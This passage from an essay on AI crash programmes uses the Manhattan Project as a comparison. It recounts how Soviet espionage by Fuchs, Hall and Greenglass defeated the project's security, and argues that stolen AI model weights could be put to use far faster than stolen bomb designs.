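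Brundage's hope has some basis, mostly in overlapping stages and advance funding. But these seem unlikely to cut a five-year programme to one year unless the goal is a small site using existing chips.

### How a crash programme lost its secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is often the model for a crash programme in AI. It cost about $2 billion at the time and produced a working bomb in roughly three years. The project's first full-scale plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up about 11 months after its construction began.

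The project also had guards, censored mail, isolated towns and strict rules about who could know what, but Soviet intelligence still got the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, described it to them in detail in June 1945, a month before its first test. The United States had relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe, although British security officers had received reports of his communist links. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed on secrets from Los Alamos, apparently without knowing about Fuchs or each other.

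The hurry made this easier. The project needed rare specialists immediately, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let scientists discuss problems across departments because he thought the work would suffer otherwise. More money would not have removed the choice between secrecy and the work. AI companies face the same choice when they decide whether to divide their researchers into compartments.

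In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. The CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two, but after Fuchs handed over the design they still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A state that steals model weights and already has enough chips could be running the model within days.
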